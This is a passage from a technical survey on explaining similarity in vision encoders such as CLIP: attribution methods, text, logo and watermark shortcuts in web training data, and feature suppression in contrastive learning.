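The entries of A add up exactly to D. They add up to the similarity f(a, b) only if the three scores that involve a reference are close to zero, and the method assumes that they are. Approximating each integral with an average over a limited number of points (50 in the experiments) adds a smaller, controllable error.

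When the assumption fails, the method can understate a feature's contribution, as the toy encoder shows. With references of zero, the method gives 1 for the object pair and 4 for the logo pair, as BiLRP does. If the encoder instead registers an object value of 0.5 in a completely black image, the object pair gets only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the logo pair still gets 4, and the total is 4.25 instead of 5. The object then seems to matter a quarter as much, even though the photographs and the encoder are the same.

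According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), BiLRP and integrated Jacobians have the same form. Each multiplies two matrices, one per input, that relate input features to embedding entries. BiLRP computes its matrices with layer-by-layer rules, while integrated Jacobians average derivatives along a path.

### Testing the explanations of CLIP

Moeller and colleagues tested their method by removing image patches in order of their attribution scores and recording how fast the similarity to the caption fell. For OpenAI's CLIP, the area under the resulting curve was 16.3 (lower is better), compared with 20.5 for removing patches at random and between 20.3 and 24.0 for four rival methods. None of the rivals was much better than random on images, but one of them, InteractionLIME, did about as well as their method on captions.

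Another test used photographs in which people had drawn boxes around objects. The team selected a word in the caption, such as "clock", and checked whether the patch with the highest score for that word lay inside the clock's box. It did in 79.0% of cases on the COCO collection, compared with 54.6% for the best competing method.

Box tests like this have a serious drawback for finding Clever Hans effects. An explanation scores well by pointing at the object, so if the model relies on the background, an accurate explanation will lose marks for pointing there. The score also depends partly on the model. The same method scored 63.3% on a version of CLIP trained on the LAION collection and 83.2% after that model had further training on COCO. Moeller and colleagues sorted the worst failures by hand, and about half involved objects that usually appear together, as in bathrooms or on baseball fields.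 In these cases, CLIP may have matched the word to its usual surroundings, or the method may have credited the wrong patch, and the box test does not show which happened.

### Weighted Banzhaf interactions

In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) instead hide parts of the input. The Banzhaf index comes from game theory and measures how much a player adds to the coalitions it could join. Here, the players are image patches and text tokens.

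The method, FixLIP, hides a random selection of patches and tokens, keeping each one visible with probability p, and records the similarity. It repeats this many times and then fits a formula that predicts the similarity from whatever is visible:

similarity ≈ e₀ + Σ_i e_i + Σ_ij e_ij.

The first sum runs over the visible patches and tokens, and the second over the visible pairs. The fitted value e_ij estimates how much similarity a pair adds beyond what its members add separately. In the toy example, the logo pair would get 4, because that part of the score appears only when both logos are visible.

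The choice of p matters because an image with most of its patches missing is unlike anything in the model's training data. The ordinary Banzhaf index uses p = 0.5, which weights all selections of patches equally. Setting p = 0.7 gives more weight to images with most of their patches intact.

FixLIP saves time by hiding parts of the image and parts of the caption separately. A thousand versions of the image and a thousand of the caption take 2,000 encoder runs, and comparing every image version with every caption version gives a million similarity scores. Because FixLIP uses only these scores, it could in principle work on a model whose inner layers are inaccessible, as long as the user can hide parts of the input.

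Baniecki and colleagues compared FixLIP with Moeller and colleagues' method and with several methods that score single features. In one test, they combined four ImageNet photographs into one image and wrote a caption naming one to four of the objects. They scored each explanation by the share of its total attribution that has the correct sign, which is positive between a word and its own object and negative between a word and the other objects. A random explanation scores 0.25.

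| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (single features) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (single features) | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Weighted Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The single-feature methods perform closer to chance as the caption names more objects, the weakness that the toy encoders illustrate. Integrated Jacobians perform better when the caption names several objects.

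FixLIP did better when Baniecki and colleagues inserted and deleted the patches and tokens that each explanation ranked highest. Integrated Jacobians did poorly, although they had done best in Moeller and colleagues' deletion test. That test removed parts of only one input, while the newer one removed parts of both. Baniecki and colleagues think integrated Jacobians do worse because the method scores only image–text pairs. It omits what a patch contributes by itself and how patches of the same image affect one another.

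FixLIP also scored best on a test of how well an explanation predicts the similarity of randomly masked inputs. This result is less impressive because the method fits its formula to exactly this kind of data.

One of their examples is close to a Clever Hans effect. The caption mentions a doll and two parking meters, and the strongest interaction linked the token "doll" to an image patch showing the word "dollar". The model apparently matched the spelling, so a high similarity for this pair would have been partly accidental.

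### How far to trust the explanations

Each of these methods has settings that affect its results. Integrated Jacobians depend on the reference inputs, and the Banzhaf method depends on p and on how it hides a patch. BiLRP has a setting γ that gives extra weight to positive connections in the network. In the digit test, a small positive γ gave the best agreement with the ground truth, and γ = 0 produced spurious negative scores. CLIP has no such ground truth, so researchers choose γ by experience or keep their software's default values, as Kauffmann and colleagues did. BiLRP's scores are guaranteed to add up to the similarity only in networks without bias terms, the constants that a neuron adds to its sum.

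How the scores are drawn also affects which contributions are visible. Eberle and colleagues raise the scores to a chosen power before drawing the lines, and they warn that a high power can hide contributions spread over many features. A logo would remain visible because its contribution is concentrated in a few patches, but a faint tint across the whole image could disappear even if it accounted for much of the similarity.

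Limited compute restricts how much of a model researchers can examine. A version of CLIP with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs of features for a single image and caption. For larger inputs, Baniecki and colleagues keep only the most important patches and tokens. Keeping the top 72, for example, leaves 2,556 pairs, but could miss an important pair whose members matter little individually. Moeller and colleagues usually stop at a late layer because continuing to the pixels takes a lot of compute. By that layer, the network has already mixed information between patches, so a score for the corner patch may partly reflect something elsewhere in the image.

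The number of image pairs also grows quickly. The 400 test photographs in the truck task form 79,800 pairs. BiLRP can reuse each photograph's LRP maps, so computing the explanations is less of an obstacle than inspecting them, and someone has to choose a few pairs to inspect.

Moeller and colleagues cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that attribution methods have fundamental limitations, and they caution especially against using a score to infer what would happen if a feature changed. For example, suppose one entry of an encoder's embedding grows with the size of a logo until the logo reaches size 1, then stays constant. An attribution method that uses a blank image as its baseline gives a logo of size 2 full credit for that entry, yet halving the logo would leave the embedding unchanged.

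A person still has to judge whether a match is irrelevant to the task. Eberle and colleagues treated the match on the corner flag as a Clever Hans effect because they wanted to know whether the network could follow a moving player. For a program that searches a video archive for frames from the same scene, a stationary flag would be a good clue.

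## Text, logos and watermarks in web image-caption data

CLIP matched two images of garbage trucks largely by a logo, unlike the encoders trained on images alone. The captions in CLIP's training data are a likely reason. Web captions often repeat words printed in the image, so a model can match an image to its caption by recognizing those words.

During training, CLIP has to match a batch of images to their captions. Suppose a batch includes a photograph of a dog, a wine bottle labelled "vintage" with the caption "vintage wine", and the cover of a novel with the title as its caption. To match the photograph, the model has to recognise the dog. It can match the bottle by recognising a bottle or by reading the label. It usually has to read the novel's cover, because the picture rarely reveals the title. Training rewards a correct match however the model found it, so pairs like the last two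 teach it to read. Reading is a valid way to match captions, but it becomes a shortcut when someone uses the model to recognise objects.

### How often captions repeat words in the image

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured the overlap in LAION-2B, the English part of a public collection of web images that many groups have used for training. They ran text-recognition software on 1.99 billion images and found text in 54.6% of them. They then compared that text with the captions:

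overlap = |C ∩ T| / |C|

C is the set of words in the caption and T is the set of words the software found in the image. For the caption "vintage wine from Bordeaux" and a label with the words "vintage", "Bordeaux" and "1998", the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Extra words in the image don't lower the overlap, so a crowded poster can easily reach a high value. A word like "from" counts as much as a name.

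The average overlap was 15.4% across the whole collection and 28.2% among images with text. These figures are too low because the software misspells some words. Lin and colleagues also used fuzzy matching, which accepts words that differ by a few letters, and the averages rose to 30.5% and 55.8%. Fuzzy matching probably accepts some accidental matches, so the true averages are likely to lie between the exact and fuzzy results.

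Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a much smaller check, reported in *T-MARS*. They sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand according to what in the image matched the caption. Both the text in the image and the rest of the picture matched in 19.1% of pairs. Only the text matched in another 20.7%, including many book covers.

### Painting out the words

These figures show that a model could match many pairs by reading the text in the image, but not that CLIP does. To test this, Lin and colleagues painted out the words that each image shared with its caption, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and recomputed the CLIP score, which is the cosine similarity of the image and caption embeddings. As a control, they painted out areas of each image at the positions where other images had words shared with their captions.

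| Images | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| With text, unchanged | 0.336 |
| With text, shared words painted out | 0.299 |
| With text, random areas painted out | 0.334 |
| Without text | 0.322 |

The control shows that damage from painting accounts for almost none of the drop. At 0.037, the drop is large relative to the narrow range of these scores. LAION accepted English pairs only if they scored at least 0.28. The average image with text scored 0.056 above that threshold, and the drop removed about two-thirds of that margin. Without the shared words, these images also scored lower than images that never had text.

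The test used the same OpenAI model that had selected the pairs for LAION. Pairs selected because of their text are therefore over-represented, and the drop would probably be smaller on unselected web images. Some images scored higher once their text was removed, presumably because the text had nothing to do with the caption.

### Models trained on repeated captions

Lin and colleagues also trained small CLIP models from scratch on subsets of LAION-2B. The results below are for models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, each trained on three million image-caption pairs. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give a zero-shot accuracy of 0.1%.

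| Training subset | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 20.4% | 25.6% |
| No text in any image | 22.8% | 28.2% |
| Text in every image | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| Text in every image, no shared words | 19.3% | 24.7% |
| Text in every image, overlap of at least 30% | 3.1% | 13.7% |
| Text in every image, overlap of at least 80% | 1.2% | 9.6% |

Text in the images did little harm unless the captions repeated it, as one would expect if the model learns to read the text whenever that is enough to solve the training task. Some of the harm may instead come from shorter captions, because captions that overlap heavily with the image text also tend to be shorter and so give the model less to learn from.

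To measure reading directly, the team rendered common words on blank backgrounds and computed the similarity between each image and its word. The model trained only on images with text scored higher than the models trained on random or text-free images. Raising the overlap further did not improve reading, which the team also attributes to the shorter captions.

Users may want a model to read text in images. The team trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, on similar subsets. It correctly answered 19.1% of questions about text in photographs after training on images with text, and 13.7% after training on images without. But it was better at finding the right ordinary photograph for a caption after training on images without text, scoring 50.0% compared with 42.9%.

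### When a word overrides the object

A misleading word in an image can change the answer of a model that can read. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, describes a 2021 result by Goh and colleagues in which CLIP classified an object with a handwritten label as whatever was written on the label. Pasting a copyright tag onto a picture of a Ferrari is the same kind of test, since both add a cue that doesn't match the right answer.

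Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, repeated the test on a larger scale with 1,162 photographs, each showing an everyday object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. They made a clean version of every photograph by painting over the word in the colour of the note, so that only the word differed. The model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note.

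On average, the word lowered the accuracy of 99 image-text models by 26 percentage points. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a widely used version of CLIP, fell from 99.1% to 40.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so this model's answers matched the word more often than the object. Larger notes lowered accuracy further. Models that divide the image into smaller patches tended to do worse, perhaps because they can detect smaller letters.

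Chat models that accept images often use such an encoder. All the LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested use one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders. These models' accuracy on the photographs with notes ranged from 39.5% to 84.9%, and the version with the largest language model did best. GPT-4o scored 96.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91.1%, but these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test offered only two answers.

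### How CLIP filtered the data for later models

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built the full LAION-5B collection by filtering web images with CLIP. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and took images that had alt-text, the description that a browser can show or read aloud in place of an image. They then computed CLIP scores with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and discarded English pairs below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. The filter removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion.

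Filtering image-caption pairs with OpenAI's CLIP can create a feedback loop. CLIP gives high scores to pairs where text in the image matches the caption, so these pairs are more likely to pass the filter. Models trained on the filtered data therefore learn more about reading text, and if developers use one of these models to filter the next dataset, it may also give such pairs high scores.

Lin and colleagues found that a high CLIP score can be a sign of poor training data. They selected image-caption pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 when they painted out all the text in the image. These pairs had a mean score of 0.376, but a model trained on three million of them reached only 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose score rose without the text had a lower mean score, 0.319, but the model trained on them reached 18.1%.

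Westerhoff and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the filter passes on the weakness. They compared models with the same design and training method, trained on different versions of CommonPool, a collection of web images with very little filtering. On the photographs with sticky notes, the model trained on the basic pool was 88.7% accurate, compared with 79.2% for a model trained on data filtered by LAION's rule and 71.2% for the model trained on pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had scored highly.

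The comparison doesn't separate being misled by words in images from general ability. Maini and colleagues report that CLIP-score filtering on a smaller sample of the same pool raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3%. The model trained on the basic pool may therefore resist misleading words partly because it learned less overall, including how to read.

The CLIP filter also can't be the original source of CLIP's ability to read text in images, since OpenAI had no earlier CLIP to filter the first model's data. Conceptual 12M, which was filtered with rules instead of CLIP, has text in 37% of its images. The average exact overlap between that text and the captions is 6.2%, compared with 15.4% for LAION-2B. Web data therefore contains captions that repeat text in the image even without the CLIP filter, which probably increases their share. It is less clear whether each generation of models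 ends up worse. Lin and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-2B, responded more strongly to printed words than OpenAI's CLIP, but the OpenAI models were easier to mislead with sticky notes.

### Filters that remove text-dominated pairs

The simplest remedy is to drop every image that contains text. Lin and colleagues did this, applied several quality filters and trained a CLIP model on the remaining 107 million pairs. The model's similarity score between images of printed words and the same words as text was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 52.6% against 63.3%, but OpenAI trained on about four times as much data, so the missing text may not explain the gap.

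Dropping every image with text also discards the wine bottle, which has a useful picture as well as a useful label. Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS to keep such pairs. It works in three steps:

1. Software finds the areas of the image that contain text. It doesn't need to read the text, which makes this step about ten times cheaper than a filter that does.
2. The program fills those areas with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
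3. A CLIP model scores the masked image against the original caption, and the program discards the half of the pairs with the lowest scores.

If a caption matches only the text in its image, removing that text sharply lowers the image-caption score, and the pair is likely to be filtered out. Training then uses the original images, with their text.

On 64 million LAION pairs, T-MARS raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5% with the same amount of computation. A filter that reads the text in images and removes those whose text repeats the caption reached 29.1%. Keeping the half of pairs with the highest ordinary CLIP scores gave 25.7%, slightly worse than no filtering.

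T-MARS also discards good data. Of the 500 pairs sorted by hand, it removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text matched the caption. But it removed 50 of the 96 in which both text and picture matched, and 76 of the 234 with a matching picture and no text. About half of the 250 discarded pairs had a useful picture, partly because T-MARS still relies on CLIP to judge the masked image, and CLIP scores are noisy.

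On DataComp, a public benchmark for data filters, Maini and colleagues also report a lower score for T-MARS (29.4%) than for CLIP-score filtering (32.8%) on retrieval, the task of finding the right image or caption. The gap may come from a copying error, because the retrieval figures for four of the rival methods, including CLIP-score filtering, are identical to their averages over all tasks. The unfiltered data's score differs between papers too, with Lin and colleagues giving 21.9% and Maini and colleagues 25.8%.

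A separate experiment by Maini and colleagues explains why it helps to keep mixed pairs. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs and added one type of pair at a time. Pairs with a useful picture raised accuracy by about the same amount whether the image contained no text, unrelated text or text that repeated the caption. Pairs in which only the text in the image matched the caption lowered accuracy about as much as pairs with the wrong caption.

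These benchmarks mostly measure visual recognition, so they don't show how much T-MARS reduces misreading. A model can still learn to read from the mixed pairs that remain.

### Watermarks

A watermark, often a semi-transparent name or logo, shows who owns an image. It may be unrelated to the caption, but a model can learn it as a shortcut if it appears more often with some subjects than with others. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that found a well-known case in ImageNet, where a watermark in Chinese characters often appears on pictures of cartons. Models ranging from a ResNet-50 to large image-text models had learned to associate the characters with cartons.

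The best estimate of how common watermarks are comes from *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether dataset builders respect owners' wishes. It found watermarks on 106 of 955 random CommonPool images (11%, with a margin of error of about two points either way) and on 176 of 1,308 random LAION-5B images (13.5%). The study didn't test whether models rely on watermarks.

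Filtering out watermarked images automatically is difficult. LAION published a watermark score for each image, but at the usual threshold only 34% of flagged images had a watermark, and the score missed about half of the watermarked images. With another detector, 97% of flagged images had a watermark on a standard test set, but only 43% did on CommonPool. Lee and colleagues found that such detectors often mistake ordinary text for a watermark. A poorly designed watermark filter could therefore remove many harmless photographs of shops and street signs.

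### Logos and unrelated text

Qraitem and colleagues asked whether logos, or words that aren't class names, can also mislead CLIP. They searched Conceptual 12M for images of graphics and text, and sorted about 87,000 of them into plain text, graphics with text, and graphics without text. They removed any text that exactly matched a class name.

They then pasted each one onto photographs of other classes, at about a tenth of the image's size, and counted how often the model switched to a chosen wrong answer. For example, they looked for a logo that would make a model label a young person as "senior". They kept the most effective items, found the best position for each and tested them on new photographs.

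A pasted logo might change a model's answer just by covering something important. To rule this out, the team masked the same area of each photograph and kept only the photographs the model still classified correctly. This control is stricter than those in many earlier tests of misleading words.

The tests covered CLIP, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP with a different training objective) and LLaVA on five tasks, including identifying age, country and aircraft type. A single piece of text or a single graphic changed the answer in up to 90% of cases, and some combinations came close to 100%. Text misled the models most effectively, followed by graphics with text and then graphics without text. CLIP was the easiest to mislead. Larger encoders were more vulnerable to text, and training on data filtered by the DataComp method helped only slightly. Text and graphics chosen to mislead one model often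 misled others too.

The team searched for the items that worked best, so the success rates describe a worst case, not how often a logo in an ordinary photograph changes the answer. The "unrelated" text was also often close to the target, as with "senors" for "senior" and "J^P^N" for "Japan". These examples are better evidence that CLIP tolerates bad spelling than that it has learned odd associations.

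Among the graphics without text, red and white designs pushed the answer toward Japan, and medical symbols pushed it toward "senior". Qraitem and colleagues attribute these effects to accidental associations in the training data, which is plausible for the medical symbols. But a brown logo may suggest "brown hair" simply because the model has learned the word "brown" and responds to the colour.

They also tried adding a description of the pasted item to the prompt, such as "with the word 'senior' written on it". This lowered success rates by up to 15%, and it helped least with graphics that had no text.

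### Newer encoders and datasets

Most of these measurements concern encoders and datasets from 2021 to 2023, but the weakness remains. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues found that added words misled all five versions of CLIP they tested, and that a cat with "Goose" written over it was classified as a goose. They traced much of the problem to particular attention heads, the parts of the encoder that determine which patches to combine. Weakening these heads while the model was running restored much of the lost accuracy.

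In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) selected 103.8 million image-caption pairs from 2.9 billion and used several models to write new captions. They also blocked stock-photo sites, then removed 3.36 million images that detectors flagged as watermarked. These were about 3% of the images that had reached this step, well below the 13.5% that Lee and colleagues found in LAION-5B. Blocking the stock-photo sites had already removed some watermarked images, but the difference suggests that many remain.

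Recaptioning could break the link between captions and the words printed in images, but only if the captioning model describes the scene instead of copying the text. One of MONET's examples is a diagram of a plant whose original caption repeats the printed heading. The shortest new caption mentions the flower, roots, stems and leaves, and the presence of text. A longer one, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, quotes the heading in full and lists the diagram's labels, so a model could still match it to the image by reading the text.

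Nearly half of MONET's images come from LAION-2B, so they had already passed OpenAI's CLIP filter. Aubin and colleagues used MONET to train an image generator, so the dataset's effect on the shortcuts an encoder learns is still unknown.

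## How training objectives amplify some features and suppress others

Every training objective favours some features over others. CLIP, for example, learned to read text in images because reading helps match images to captions. SimCLR and CLIP both use a contrastive loss, which rewards a feature only if it helps the encoder pick out the right partner from a batch of candidates. Once a few easy features are enough for this, the loss does little to make the encoder learn harder ones, an effect called feature suppression.

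### The contrastive loss on one batch

SimCLR makes two views of each image, so a batch of n images gives 2n views. If view j is the partner of view i, the loss for view i is

ℓ_i = −log [ exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s_ik / τ) ].

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, their dot product after scaling each to length 1. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction is the partner's share of a total over all the other views, so the loss is low when the partner is much more similar to view i than the rest are. CLIP's loss has the same form, with the batch's captions as the candidates.

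Suppose a batch contains photographs of an angler holding a salmon, a garbage truck and a dog. The first view of the angler has five candidates: its partner and four negatives. An encoder that gives every candidate the same similarity has a loss of −log(1/5) = 1.61. Now suppose the encoder detects people, and this gives the partner a similarity of 0.9 and the negatives 0.1. With τ = 0.2, the loss is

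−log [ 90 / (90 + 4 × 1.65) ] = 0.07.

Learning to recognise the salmon could reduce this loss by at most another 0.07.

If a second angler with a different fish replaces the dog, every pair of angler views has a similarity of 0.9 and the loss rises to 1.11. Training now pushes the encoder to tell the anglers apart, but it could do so by their jackets or the scenery behind them.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, multiply the loss by τ and split it into two terms:

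τℓ_i = −s_ij + τ log Σ_{k≠i} exp(s_ik / τ).

The first term of the contrastive loss rewards similar embeddings for the two views of an image. The second rewards embeddings that are spread out, but it needs only a little information to reach its best value. Ten yes-or-no facts per image, or 10 bits, can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 images. Each extra bit doubles the batch needed to make it useful, so 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

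### What cropping and caption matching favour

Two views of a photograph share only the features that both sets of alterations preserve. Suppose each crop is half as wide and half as tall as the photograph and is equally likely to lie anywhere within it. Every crop then contains the centre, but a small logo one-tenth of the way in from the left and bottom edges appears in only 4% of crops, and in both crops of about 1 in 600 pairs. SimCLR's actual crops vary in size, which makes the difference less extreme.

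Kauffmann and colleagues use the cropping in training to explain why SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched photographs by the anglers' bodies instead of their fish. A person in the middle of the picture usually appears in both crops and is enough to identify the photograph. They suggest that the encoders ignored the truck logos because the logos were near the edge. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training encoders with different crops.

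Cropping can also create a shortcut, because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours. Chen and colleagues note that SimCLR learns much worse embeddings if training does not also shift the colours at random. They knew about this shortcut and could remove it, but nobody has an equally simple way to remove people from photographs.

Caption matching favours text, faces and other identifying marks. CLIP can match a caption that names a politician by recognising the politician's face, and the rest of the picture may add little. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the model began to recognise text in images early in the project and kept improving. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings of sentences rendered as images was 80.5% accurate on SST-2, a test of whether a film review is positive or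 negative.

Suppression was only partial in the fish experiment. On fish photographs without people, linear classifiers built on CLIP, Barlow Twins and SimCLR reached 82.5%, 81.1% and 78.4% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the network trained with labels. With 16 kinds of fish to choose from, the classifiers could not have reached this accuracy unless the embeddings contained some information about the fish or their surroundings. A coral reef, for instance, would help identify an anemone fish.

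### Controlled tests

Chen and colleagues tested suppression with images whose competing features they controlled. They placed two handwritten digits on a 112-by-112-pixel canvas. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranged from 20 to 80. They trained one network with SimCLR and another with labels, using the same crops, and then tested how well a linear probe could recognise the small digit on its own.

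| Width of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| 40 pixels | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.2% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 24.9% | 88.5% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 20.3% | 39.9% |

An untrained network recognised the small digit with about 17% accuracy, so SimCLR with τ = 0.2 learned almost nothing about that digit once the other was 60 pixels wide. Its accuracy on the larger digit was at least 98.7% throughout. A lower temperature delayed the collapse in small-digit accuracy but did not prevent it.

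Another test used ImageNet photographs with handwritten digits pasted onto them, and varied the number of different digit images. With more digit images, SimCLR's embeddings became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. The number of digit images had little effect on a network trained with ImageNet's labels.

In the most extreme test, Chen and colleagues attached a random number to each photograph as extra colour channels, with the same values at every pixel. The crops and colour changes did not change these channels, so both views of a photograph had the same number. On the small photographs in CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Larger batches and other contrastive losses did not solve the problem. A patient number printed on an X-ray would be a real-world counterpart, although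 a crop can cut it off. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their test images are not realistic.

### Why a lower loss can mean worse features

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that better optimisation cannot be relied on to prevent suppression. They consider an idealised case with unlimited negatives, in which the values of each feature are spread evenly over a sphere and the embeddings lie on a sphere of the same dimension. An encoder that outputs only one feature, whichever it is, achieves the lowest possible loss because it gives both views of an image the same embedding and spreads different images evenly. An encoder that ignores a feature can therefore have the same loss as one that represents it. The proof does not show which solution training will find.

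One study trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of images that combine ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. It then fitted linear probes for each feature. Probes on encoders with a lower loss tended to predict colour better, but shape and texture worse. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss could therefore mean choosing a poor one for recognising shapes.

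Lowering the temperature puts more weight on the negatives most similar to the image. This improved the encoder's representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. A second proof explains the trade-off by showing that if the image's partner and all the negatives share a feature, the best encoder discards it. For example, if every image in a batch shows an angler, detecting a person does not help the encoder tell them apart.

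Robinson and colleagues also proposed a remedy that subtracts a small amount ε from the partner's similarity and adds it to every negative's. With ε = 0.1, the loss in the first fishing example rises from 0.07 to 0.18, so the encoder can reduce the loss more by learning about the fish. Training on the average of the ordinary and modified losses improved the probes for colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. The benefit was smaller on ordinary photographs, where accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to at most 81.1%.

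*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) lists the temperature, alterations that destroy a feature, and a bias in how the loss spreads the embeddings as other causes of feature suppression. Its method learns new features in stages while trying to preserve the earlier ones.

Researchers also define suppression differently. For Robinson and colleagues, an encoder suppresses a feature if changing the feature leaves the distribution of embeddings unchanged. By this definition, even the small digit with an accuracy of 20.3% may not be completely suppressed. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), a study of leukaemia diagnosis, starts from a chosen list of features and counts any that the representation does not fully capture as suppressed. This definition would count much milder losses, but someone must first decide which features matter.

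### Encoders trained without negatives

If a contrastive loss stops rewarding new features too early, an alternative is to train the network to reproduce the whole image. A masked autoencoder does this by hiding patches and training the network to fill them in. Recognising the angler is not enough to fill in the fish, so an easy feature cannot satisfy the objective alone. Chen and colleagues found some support for this idea in their random-number test, where the extra bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, an older kind of network that learns by reconstructing its input.

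Reconstruction has a different weakness, because the network must reproduce details that few tasks need. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) warns that this may favour low-level detail over the meaning of the image. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) cites research that found pixel reconstruction less useful for perception than methods that match views. Keeping more detail may preserve the truck in the embedding, but it does not remove the logo either.

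Self-distillation trains a student network to predict a teacher network's output for another view of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. This method needs no negative examples, but it still rewards the student for encoding whatever the two views share. In preliminary experiments, Chen and colleagues found that BYOL, a method of this kind, also showed feature suppression in the random-number test.

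Some newer encoders combine self-distillation with predicting the content of hidden patches. According to *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), contrastive methods discard spatial structure when they pool the whole image into one embedding, while masked methods do not train the encoder to give altered views of the same image similar embeddings. A combined objective might therefore preserve more information about small objects such as the fish. Repeating the two-digit test on such an encoder would be a simple check.

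### Does the method matter more than the data?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that Clever Hans effects in unsupervised models come more from biases in the model and learning algorithm than from the data. Their main evidence is that different methods led to different shortcuts. CLIP relied on the truck logo, but SimCLR and Barlow Twins did not.

But the networks also learned from different data. CLIP learned from captioned web images, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned from ImageNet. The latter two both matched anglers' bodies, but they share their training images as well as their use of crops, so either could be responsible.

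The two-digit experiment is better evidence that the method matters, because both methods used the same images and crops. When the larger digit was 60 pixels, the network trained with labels recognised the small digit 99.1% of the time, compared with 24.9% for SimCLR. The data also had a large effect, as increasing the larger digit from 40 to 60 pixels reduced SimCLR's accuracy from 98.3% to 24.9%.

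*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared the embeddings of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets to test whether two models that represent one dataset similarly also represent others similarly. This consistency depended strongly on the training objective, while architecture and size seemed to matter little. However, models with the same objective often share other characteristics, and the study measured agreement between models, not reliance on shortcuts.

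CLIP models trained with the same method on different sets of captions differed greatly in how strongly they responded to printed words, so the training data matters. Encoders can also learn to represent text without captions. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes an image-only encoder trained on the 1.3% of a web collection that was richest in text. On questions about charts and text in images, it beat a CLIP model of the same size trained on the full collection by 4.3 points. But these questions test reading, which is a useful ability, and an encoder that can read does not necessarily rely on a logo to recognise a truck.

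The evidence supports the claim that the learning method can create shortcuts, but not that it generally matters more than the data. Which method performs better can also depend on the amount of data. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) compared SimCLR and CLIP after training on matching amounts of data. As the training set grew from 100,000 to 2 million images, CLIP's accuracy on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, rose from 67.7% to 84.8%, while SimCLR's fell from 70.7% to 69.0%.

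A clean test of the logo shortcut would be to train SimCLR and CLIP from scratch on the same captioned images, then train both again after painting out the words that each image shares with its caption, keeping the architecture, number of images and amount of training fixed. Repeating each run from different random starting points would show how much results vary by chance. Researchers could then paste logos onto truck photographs and measure how far each encoder's embeddings move. This would show the effect of the training method, the effect of the painted-out words, and whether those words affect CLIP more than SimCLR. Only CLIP uses the captions, so part of any difference between the methods could still come from the information in them.

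Testing whether cropping is the main reason for the fish result would require training SimCLR on the same images with the same loss but different crops. If SimCLR still matched anglers' bodies when both views contained the whole photograph, cropping could not be the main reason.

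## Finding spurious features with sparse dictionaries and automatic labels

Second-order attribution explains one pair of inputs at a time, and an auditor has to choose the pairs. A sparse dictionary lets the auditor examine the encoder as a whole. It represents each embedding as a combination of a few features from a single dictionary, which the auditor can search for features that respond to watermarks, logos or hospital markings. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers use a second model to label them.

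### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an embedding are hard to interpret because each usually reflects several unrelated features. A common explanation is that the encoder represents more features than it has numbers, so features have to share them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these features. It learns a dictionary of directions in the embedding space and describes each embedding using only a few of them.

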